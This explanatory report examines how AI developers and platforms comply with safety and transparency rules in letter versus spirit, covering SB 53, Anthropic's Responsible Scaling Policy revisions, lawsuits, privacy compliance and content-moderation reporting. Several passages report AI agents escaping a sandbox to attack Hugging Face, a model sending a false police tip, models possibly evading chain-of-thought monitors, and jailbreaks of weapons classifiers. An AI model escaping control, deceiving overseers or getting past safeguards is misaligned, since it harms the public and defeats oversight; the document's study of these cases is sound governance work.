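The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the letter of the rules. OpenAI's reply can be read as an appeal to their purpose, because it points to safety work it did under another document. The reply resembles the creative non-compliance that Meers and colleagues found among people who broke Covid-19 rules while claiming to respect their aim, except that OpenAI does not admit to breaking any rules.

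OpenAI's promise is looser than the accusation suggests. The company did not promise to publish a tier by name, and the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" lets it argue that it need not always use tiers. It also called the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern models that improve themselves. The missing labels alone might therefore not break the framework.

The missing assessment of loss of control is harder to defend. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could cause harm on a large enough scale. Either OpenAI made that estimate for these models and owed the public a summary of the results, or it did not and failed to do what its framework describes. OpenAI could rebut this criticism by identifying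 passages in its system cards that assess the same risk under another name, but it does not identify any in the statements that Forlini quotes.

Whether the substitution served the purpose of transparency varies by category.

| Risk category | Nearest result under the Preparedness Framework | Could a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High and Critical, in nearly the same words as Tiers 2 and 3 | Yes |
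| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High and Critical for biological and chemical threats, in nearly the same words as Tiers 2 and 3 | Yes, for biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None | OpenAI defined no tiers |
| Loss of control | A rating for self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk | No |

A reader who knows that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3, so the missing label withholds almost nothing from the public. Publishing the loss-of-control tier would have added important information, because OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 includes the ability to evade monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In August, OpenAI announced that its monitors read Astra's chain of thought whenever the model works as an agent, including during training and evaluation. If Astra has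 reached Tier 2, those monitors might miss the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

On the available evidence, this case does not meet the definition of letter-of-the-law compliance. On tier labels, OpenAI may have departed from the rule's text but largely served its purpose. On loss of control, it seems to have satisfied neither the text nor the purpose, unless it can point to an equivalent assessment. If a court found three violations, the fines could total at most $3 million.

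OpenAI wrote the legal document to satisfy regulators, but the older policy seems to have guided what the company tested and published. This could be symbolic compliance, if the legal document had little effect on these releases. Or OpenAI may have done the work the document described without rewriting the system cards to match its new headings. Internal records of the loss-of-control assessments would help settle this.

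### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case predates SB 53 and concerns voluntary promises. In 2023, the company promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety evaluations. In Seoul in 2024, it made further commitments on testing and transparency. Neither set of commitments included a deadline for publishing a model card.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". Within days it opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. It published a model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

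Critics argued that Google had released a powerful model to the public before telling them about its risks. In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) described a concern in civil society that Google DeepMind was failing its commitments "through a novel way to release new models". In an open letter in August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul.

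Google replied that an experimental release is limited and meant to gather feedback before the full launch. It said it had already tested the model for safety and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. It later maintained that it was meeting its Seoul commitments.

Of the three releases, this one best fits the definition of letter-of-the-law compliance. The promise set no deadline, so Google could plausibly say that publishing a model card three weeks later kept it. Google could also say that the promise did not yet cover an experimental release, although that argument weakened once anyone could use the model for free. The promise's purpose is reasonably clear, because a safety report is most useful to people when they are deciding whether to rely on a model, and to outside researchers before many people have the model.

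The delay only partly defeated that purpose. Google published the card two months before it declared the model generally available in June, which was earlier than its own reading required. Three weeks of public use without a card did only modest harm if nothing went wrong in that time. The harm would be greater if every developer labeled its launches experimental for months, because the public would then routinely use new models before seeing any safety results.

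SB 53 now requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, so they can no longer argue about the deadline. They still have some room to argue that a model labeled "experimental" has not been released. The law does not count a model as deployed if the developer shares it mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. That exception suits a small group of outside testers. A developer could try to stretch it to cover an "experimental" version with millions of users, but a court would have good reason to ask whether most of those users were helping to develop or evaluate the model.

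### The November 2026 complaint against five companies

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies from developing more advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI made the request in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*.

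The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. They argue that developing these models creates a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of life, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on past incidents and possible future harm, and their legal theory does not depend on any safety framework. Private groups have a practical reason to choose this law, since only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53.

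As evidence of past harm, the nonprofits cite the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents, including an agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. For future harm, they rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. As evidence that Anthropic should stop, they also cite its share-offering filing, which warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

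The nonprofits object to letting the companies write the rules at all. Claims Journal quotes their argument that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". This is not an accusation of letter-of-the-law compliance, because the nonprofits do not need to show that any company exploited the wording of a rule.

Claims under California's Unfair Competition Law face serious legal obstacles. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the disputed practice, which is difficult to show for a disaster that has not happened. The companies may also argue that the legislature considered the risks of frontier models and chose disclosure over a ban. California courts do not let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But SB 53 does not say that a developer who meets its requirements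 may build whatever it likes, so complying with it may not protect the companies from such a claim.

As of December 5, 2026, the case was apparently still at its opening stage, with no reported ruling. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) still treated it as a new lawsuit on November 17. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits sued, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

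### What the Attorney General has done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly accused any company of violating SB 53 over the disputed releases. In February 2026, Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state AI laws but would not say whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex.

California Attorney General Bonta acted only after the Hugging Face attack. His office announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring whether the AI industry more broadly complied with California law.

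On November 16, four days after the nonprofits sued, Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

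The state's deception claim is the most relevant to compliance on paper. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. To prove the claim, the state has to compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, but doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a clause in a framework. OpenAI had worded some of its public statements carefully. Two months before the attack, it wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing connections). That may have described the design accurately, but it could have given readers too much confidence in the sandbox.

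In its February system card, OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring did not prevent harm and that it needed to prepare for more capable systems. The state could cite this as evidence that OpenAI knew about the weakness five months before the attack. OpenAI could respond that the card shows it was open about the problem and working on it.

Officials in other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. Claims Journal reports that Florida sued in June 2026, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing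 self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values.

General laws appeal to officials because a court can use them to order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for a capped fine. A company also can't avoid a general law by drafting its framework loosely. But a developer can learn little in advance from the terms "unfair" and "nuisance" about which tests or safeguards it needs.

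### Who gets accused

The GPT-5.3-Codex case shows that a company can explain what its own safety rule means after it has a release to defend, and that months can pass without any public ruling on whether the company was right. Such cases don't show how often this happens, because researchers hear only about the releases that somebody chose to challenge.

Both accusations against OpenAI came from the Midas Project, and Fortune covered both. OpenAI is a natural target because it is famous, releases models often, and publishes long documents that critics can search for contradictions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute depended on OpenAI's admissions that its wording was ambiguous and its monitoring fell short. If a less open company had made the same decision and published nothing about it, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence.

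The number of accusations against a company is a poor measure of its misconduct. Suppose one company makes 40 promises that outsiders can check and breaks 5 percent of them, while another makes 4 and breaks half. Each has two visible breaches, but the second company's rate is ten times as high. A third company that promises nothing specific has no visible breaches. If journalists rank companies by the number of accusations, every company has a reason to publish less.

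SB 53 also gives watchdogs a reason to allege that a company broke its promise, because that makes a stronger case than arguing that the company kept its promise in a way that defeated the purpose. The Midas Project framed both of its complaints about OpenAI as violations of the law. When a company follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, critics have no broken clause to point to, so the press probably underreports such cases.

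The people who make these accusations have commitments of their own. Encode, where Calvin works, co-sponsored SB 53 and wants the state to enforce it. Such commitments affect which cases become public, but they don't make Calvin's reading of the clause wrong, and anyone can check it against the framework. News coverage also affects how readers see the evidence. The first version of Fortune's February story gave readers a different impression from the one that replaced it later that day, which had a new headline making clear that OpenAI disputed the charge and placed the company's denial higher up.

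To find out how common these problems are, a researcher would need to check every release by every developer that SB 53 covers against the framework in force when it came out. The check would have to include releases that nobody complained about.

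## What people inside firms say about compliance

Outsiders can compare a release with the safety framework in force at the time, but they can't see why a company chose one reading of its own rule over another, as employees sometimes can. The fullest account from a frontier AI developer is Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long post published the day Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Karnofsky argues that strict promises can make a company less honest with itself about risk.

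Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He led the rewrite, but the post gives his own views, not the company's.

### How a strict promise can distort a judgement

Under the old policy, Anthropic needed stronger safeguards before taking a model past certain capability thresholds. As Karnofsky understood it, the next set of safeguards would include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it enough to have a similar effect.

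Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

Such pressure could matter because the evidence was uncertain enough for an evaluator to settle on the convenient answer without lying. Anthropic said in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

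Karnofsky also warns about burdensome requirements that add little safety. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may work hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit". He names no case of this, but his description of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard comes close. Some employees thought the standard meant that even technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access could not steal the weights. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky calls the broader aim unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the narrower one even without its limits on how much data could leave its systems, which were a main focus of the security work.

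In May 2025, just before the standard first applied, Anthropic edited it to exclude sophisticated insiders. If the earlier wording required protection against those insiders, Karnofsky's account suggests that Anthropic would have struggled to comply. However, he does not discuss the edit in those terms, and the confusion he describes makes it also plausible that the edit was an honest clarification.

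### When a promise changed what the company did

Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He suggests that a runner in a five-kilometre race will go faster by aiming for a personal record than by aiming for a world record.

Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed new classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. Many people on those teams had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same robustness without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether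 the result justified the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the defences, Karnofsky's best example, might satisfy the wording of Anthropic's commitment and still be little more than an inconvenience to a serious attacker. He estimated that about ten hours of work was enough to jailbreak almost any model.

Habryka's evidence was weaker than it first appeared. The attack he cited produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but Anthropic's protections at the time covered only biological weapons. A member of the team behind the attack wrote in the same discussion that the team later got past the biological filters too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw. So the defences made an attack harder but not impossible, and nobody can tell from a private estimate of hours how many attackers would give up.

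The policy also changed some smaller decisions. In 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

### Signs of the pressure in the public record

Anthropic's log of policy updates contains a decision of the kind Karnofsky describes. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it released version 3.0 of the policy, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model crosses that threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Opus 4.6 had crossed it, the company would have had to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them.

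Anthropic admitted that concluding the model had not crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This doubtful judgment favored the company, as Karnofsky's account would predict, but that does not show it was wrong. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, so the public got much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

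In an earlier log entry, from October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had failed to meet the "full letter" of its policy in a few instances during the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it said the delay had improved them. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The delay probably did no harm. The missing techniques matter more because leaving them out can make a model look less dangerous than it is, although Anthropic judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low. Among other lessons, Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

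### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do, regardless of what its competitors do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose risk Anthropic can't reduce to an acceptable level | Anthropic promised not to train or deploy it | Anthropic publishes its reasons if it goes ahead, and promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
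| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own task at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, which Anthropic had left largely undefined | Goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which are "not hard commitments" |

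Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports describe the dangers of its models, including some models it uses only internally, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Unlike the old thresholds, a Risk Report does not block a release, whatever its findings.

Anthropic had yet to write the details of its policy's higher safety levels, and it had also considered defining them so loosely that it could easily comply. That would have met the letter of its promise, but the company wrote that it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

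### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change to its policy in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly editing the policy just before a release. But he argues that people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to work for the company or support it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had always allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund trace the clause through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). In 2023 Anthropic reserved this right for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. It could also revise the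 whole policy.

Employees often made firmer claims in person. Habryka says that on more than a dozen occasions, Anthropic staff told him the policy bound the company as ropes bind a sailor to a mast. He also quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolding a critic for missing how clear the conditions for a pause were. Hubinger has since replied that he was describing what the text required at the time, not promising that it would never change.

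Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He wrote that this showed poor judgement and that he was among those who had acted poorly, though he thought Hubinger's remark was a bad example of this. He also recalled that the early versions contained large ambiguities on points that mattered for decisions.

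Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause, but the company gained trust from people who believed it would rarely use that clause. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had firmly promised to pause, though he says he never saw a unilateral pause as a main aim of such policies.

### Removing the incentive or removing the rule

Williams and Freund, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They describe three choices Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more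 about its risks, which is the option they prefer.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic now judges for itself whether a risk is under control. Version 3.0 recommends in several places that developers make a "strong argument" that it is. In a second post, Mowshowitz points out that each company would decide whether its own argument was strong, and writes that "maximum flexibility means requiring maximum trust". Someone who badly wants to release a model can usually find an argument that convinces them.

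To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a company builds ten models that are too dangerous to release. Under a strict rule, the company is under pressure to understate the danger, so it admits that two are dangerous, holds those back, and releases the other eight as safe. Under a flexible rule, it admits that nine are dangerous and releases all ten. The strict rule keeps two dangerous models off the market, but the public gets seven fewer warnings.

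Karnofsky does not expect a strict rule to make any frontier company pause for long on its own. Williams and Freund also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, Anthropic gave up little protection by dropping the promise and gained a better chance of honest reports.

The value of those reports depends on someone acting on them, and Karnofsky's argument is weaker on this point. He thinks that if Anthropic paused to raise an alarm in today's political climate, it would look deluded and encourage its rivals. But a government that would ignore a pause seems unlikely to respond to a document. Williams and Freund also argue that a report which admits unacceptable risk but justifies deployment will not cause the same reaction as a pause. Karnofsky puts more hope in employees who take the reports seriously and in outsiders who compare different companies' reports.

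Karnofsky acknowledges that the policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps but does little to ensure that they are good, so a company that cared nothing for safety could copy it and publish something perfunctory. He replies that such a company would also abandon a strict promise as soon as it became burdensome. That is a fair point about the pause, but it does not apply to less burdensome duties. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed unconditionally to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and to board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability. Neither duty would create the pressure that Karnofsky describes, because neither would make an honest finding ruinous.

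The early record of the Roadmap is mixed. On April 2, 2026, five weeks after publishing it, Anthropic announced that it had met two goals by launching research projects on ambitious new forms of security and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can launch a project or finish a report without becoming any safer. But Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects, as a company using the Roadmap seriously would.

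Anthropic still has some reason to avoid declaring that it has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits it to delay development as needed if it crosses the threshold with a clear lead over its competitors, until it can make a strong argument for safety. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions.

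Anthropic has revised that threshold twice since February. In the July version, it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress would suggest that this had not begun. That reading is sensible, and the company published its reasons with the change. But a flexible policy has not ended the practice of redefining thresholds as models approach them.

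### What privacy staff told researchers

Karnofsky is only one witness from one company, but researchers have interviewed many more people about privacy law, where firms have long had to work out for themselves what broad duties require. The two best-known projects reached different conclusions.

In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that broad duties gave corporate privacy officers real influence. A company can't meet an open-ended duty by filling in a form, so it needs someone with the standing to decide what the duty means for a new product. They used interviews and questionnaires for the European part of the project, described in *Privacy in Europe* (2013).

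Ari Waldman, a law professor with training in sociology, was much more pessimistic. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's own literature. He found companies treating privacy law as paperwork. When the law was vague, compliance staff often focused on the company's risk of lawsuits or investigations rather than the risk to its customers, and they used training sessions, audits and records to reduce the company's risk. When the law was clear, it often prescribed a process, and vendors sold software that could generate the required records. Waldman called the results "window dressing" in an interview with Axios. He presents his findings as an example of Edelman's theory that regulated firms come to define the law that governs them.

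For his later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman conducted 125 interviews over four years and attended design meetings and industry conferences, according to Paul Ohm's 2022 review in Jotwell. Many of the privacy staff he met were sincere and well trained, but their companies limited what they could achieve, partly by keeping specialists within narrow areas of expertise. Waldman also describes an "access trap", in which employees learned to object only to the worst proposals because colleagues who objected to everything stopped being invited to the meetings where decisions were made. A safety researcher who wants a say in an AI company's next release could face the same choice.

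The choice of interviewees may explain much of the disagreement. By Waldman's count, *Privacy on the Ground* describes nine leading privacy professionals at multinational corporations. Such leaders are more likely than most to have influence and to believe they have it. Waldman also spoke to engineers, who may see only a checklist in what the privacy chief considers a strategy. Both groups could be describing the same company accurately.

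Bamberger and Mulligan also did their early work before the GDPR existed, while Waldman studied firms as they adjusted to it and bought compliance products. Bamberger and Mulligan examined how privacy officers interpreted the law and what role they had. Waldman was more interested in whether the officers' work affected the firms' own products. A privacy officer can gain a place in senior meetings while the company collects as much data as before.

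Neither project sampled companies at random, so neither can show how common paper compliance is. It is also hard to call a programme merely symbolic without a separate measure of how well it protects people. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman about the book in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, accepted many of his criticisms but still thought privacy programmes were generally a good thing. Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner, whose thesis *Privacy Law in Practice* adds ten interviews with privacy experts, find grounds for both optimism and alarm in the earlier research. The number of knowledgeable professionals is growing, but their employers make them less effective.

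Parts of Anthropic's policy fit each account. Its public goal of resisting jailbreaks gave the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, a reason to take part in decisions across many departments, which resembles the influence Bamberger and Mulligan found. But the policy's yearly outside review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", the kind of check Waldman thinks companies mistake for protection.

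### How far to trust insiders

Karnofsky's statement about pressure sounds like an admission against his employer's interest, but it is less believable than most such admissions because it is also his main argument for a change he had spent a year promoting. His denial that Anthropic made unreasonable calls protects the company and his colleagues, and he offers no records to check it against. The February entry about Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence of the difficulty, because Anthropic wrote it about a specific decision while the old policy was still in force. Thomas's criticism of his own past statements also deserves some weight because it supported the company's critics.

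The people who speak are also not typical. Thomas and Hubinger chose to argue in public about a policy that their employer had just defended. An employee who thought a threshold decision was dishonest might have stayed silent or left. Habryka is recalling what staff told him, and nobody else can check his account apart from the written exchanges he quotes. Interview researchers can promise anonymity, which may draw out franker answers but prevents readers from checking them against a particular company's conduct.

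Confidentiality limits what people inside firms disclose, even when they are willing to talk. Karnofsky has written a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. Thomas declined to discuss whether the old policy had helped the company raise money. Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety.

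Anthropic's current policy makes dissent somewhat easier. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, and to protect those who report a breach of the policy from retaliation. It must also share each complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who could then tell if the published version understated a danger.

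## Content moderation: what reports and enforcement records show

An employee can check a company's public report against what they saw at work. Outsiders can check social media platforms' reports in a similar way, because anyone with an account can watch posts disappear, try the complaint buttons and look at the advertisements. In 2018 Germany began requiring large platforms to publish figures on the complaints they received, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) later added much broader duties.

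### Germany's complaint counts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was meant to make large social networks deal properly with illegal posts, such as incitement to hatred. From January 1, 2018, these networks had to give users a complaint procedure that was easy to recognise, directly accessible and always available (Clifford Chance, *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine*, 2019). They also had to publish a report twice a year on how they had handled complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). The maximum fine was €50 million.

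Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* describes two ways users in Germany could report content to Facebook. They could use the ordinary reporting function for posts that broke Facebook's community standards, or a separate form for complaints under the Act. Facebook's report counted only the complaints made through that form.

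Facebook reported 1,704 complaints for the first half of 2018 and YouTube reported about 215,000, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints*. Twitter, which had far fewer German users than Facebook, reported about 265,000. In the second half of the year, YouTube and Twitter each received more than 250,000 complaints and Facebook received 500, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Observers attributed Facebook's low number to its complicated complaint procedure.

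Facebook's figure was of so little use because it depended on how many people found the complaint form as well as on how many illegal posts there were. Suppose 150,000 people want to complain about illegal posts and 1 percent of them find the form. The platform reports 1,500 complaints. The next year, illegal posts double and 300,000 people want to complain, but because of a redesign only 0.5 percent find the form. The platform again reports 1,500 complaints. Both counts are correct, but a reader can't tell from them that the problem has doubled.

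In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. It found that Facebook's report listed only a fraction of users' complaints. According to a press release that Basic Thinking (2019) quotes in German, this gave the public a "distorted picture" of illegal content and of how the network dealt with it. The Office thought the form for complaints under the Act was so hard to find that many people had probably used the ordinary reporting function instead, and that Facebook should have counted those complaints too. *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019) reports that the Office also objected to incomplete information about the language skills and training of the staff who reviewed complaints.

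In the Office's view, Facebook broke the text of the reporting duty as well as defeating its purpose. Facebook had some reason to count only complaints made through the form, since everyone who filled it in had invoked the Act, whereas someone who pressed the ordinary button might have meant only that a post was offensive. But this reasoning is plausible only if people who wanted to invoke the Act could find the form, and the Act separately required that they be able to find it.

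The fine was 4 percent of the maximum and took a long time to settle. In a statement published by the Bundestag, the Office reported about 1,440 proceedings under the Act by May 31, 2020. It had dropped 583 and imposed one fine, which was not yet legally final.

The larger totals at Twitter and YouTube were also poor measures of illegal content. In the second half of 2018, Twitter deleted content in about 9 percent of the cases users reported and YouTube in about 22 percent, so the companies apparently thought most of the reported posts could stay up. Users file more mistaken complaints when the form is easy to use and fewer genuine ones when it is hidden. The total therefore means little unless the reader also knows how people reach the form and how many complaints are justified.

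### The EU's database of reasons

The statement of reasons a user receives under the DSA must specify whether the post was illegal or broke the platform's own terms, and whether software was involved in the decision. The platform must also send each statement "without undue delay", with personal data removed, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, so outsiders could hardly study individual decisions.

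The database opened on September 25, 2023. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) covers every entry that eight large social media platforms made in the database's first two months. TikTok recorded nearly 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The entries alone don't show whether X moderated far less than TikTok or reported far less of what it did.

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) compared 353 million entries that eight platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own reports. The platforms rarely filled in the database's optional fields. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. Snapchat recorded complaints from "trusted flaggers", an official status under the DSA, before anyone held that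 status. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) suggest that Snapchat confused the official status with its in-house programme of the same name.

Lawmakers allowed platforms to leave optional fields blank, even though a blank field can make an entry almost useless to a researcher. But if an entry contradicts the platform's own report, at least one of the two must be wrong, or they must use different definitions.

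### After the common templates

The Commission tried to fix this by requiring every platform to use the same report templates from July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first systematic check of the results. It compares all 630 million entries from the same eight platforms for the second half of 2025 with the first reports in the new format.

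About 99 percent of the entries recorded decisions that platforms had taken on their own initiative under their own terms. Most platforms recorded no own-initiative removals of illegal content. LinkedIn and Pinterest explained that they file a post under their terms if it breaks both the terms and the law. The database has a field for such cases, but only Snapchat used it systematically, for 29 percent of its decisions under its terms. The database therefore gives very little information about how much illegal content platforms find for themselves. Facebook's German report had a similar weakness, because it counted complaints about illegal posts under the company's own category.

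More than half of the 630 million entries also gave the type of content as "other". Pinterest and LinkedIn used this label in every entry, Instagram in 86 percent, Facebook in about 75 percent and TikTok in 8 percent. The database's design is partly to blame, because the Commission had provided no proper category for actions against accounts, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used "other" for these. Pinterest's use of the label is harder to justify. It usually added only the word "Pin", although a pin can be an image or a video and the database has categories for both. This is close to letter-of-the-law compliance, because the label is accurate but gives the reader almost no information.

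The number of decisions should roughly match in the two sources. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms, the totals were:

| Platform | Entries in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
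| X | None | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

But for complaints about illegal content, platforms sometimes recorded more resulting actions in the database than in their reports. Snapchat entered about 1.76 million in the database but only 2,961 in its report.

Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was right or why the two differed. Platforms may count in different ways, and researchers could not see an action missing from both sources. If platforms failed to submit tens of millions of required statements, they broke the rule outright. But a company that wanted to hide its moderation would be unlikely to publish the larger number itself. Because X's report was much more complete than its database entries, Trujillo and colleagues suspected that separate teams prepared them. The discrepancy looks more like symbolic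 compliance or disorganisation than a plan by lawyers.

X also submitted nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and its median delay was 31 days, while LinkedIn's was close to zero. The DSA does not define "undue delay", but a month's delay is hard to defend given LinkedIn's record. In almost all of its entries, X reported that staff had made the decision without any automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

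### An accurate system that finds almost nothing

The new templates require platforms to report how well their automated moderation works. YouTube reported that its systems for user content were 98.92 percent accurate but had a recall of 0.15 percent, meaning that they caught 0.15 percent of rule-breaking items.

The figures are compatible if few items break the rules. YouTube's precision, the share of flagged items that were violations, was 86 percent. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 1.08 percent of its items were violations. A million items would then include about 10,800 violations, and the systems would catch about 16 of them. A system that never flagged anything would be right about the other 989,200 items, so it would also be 98.92 percent accurate.

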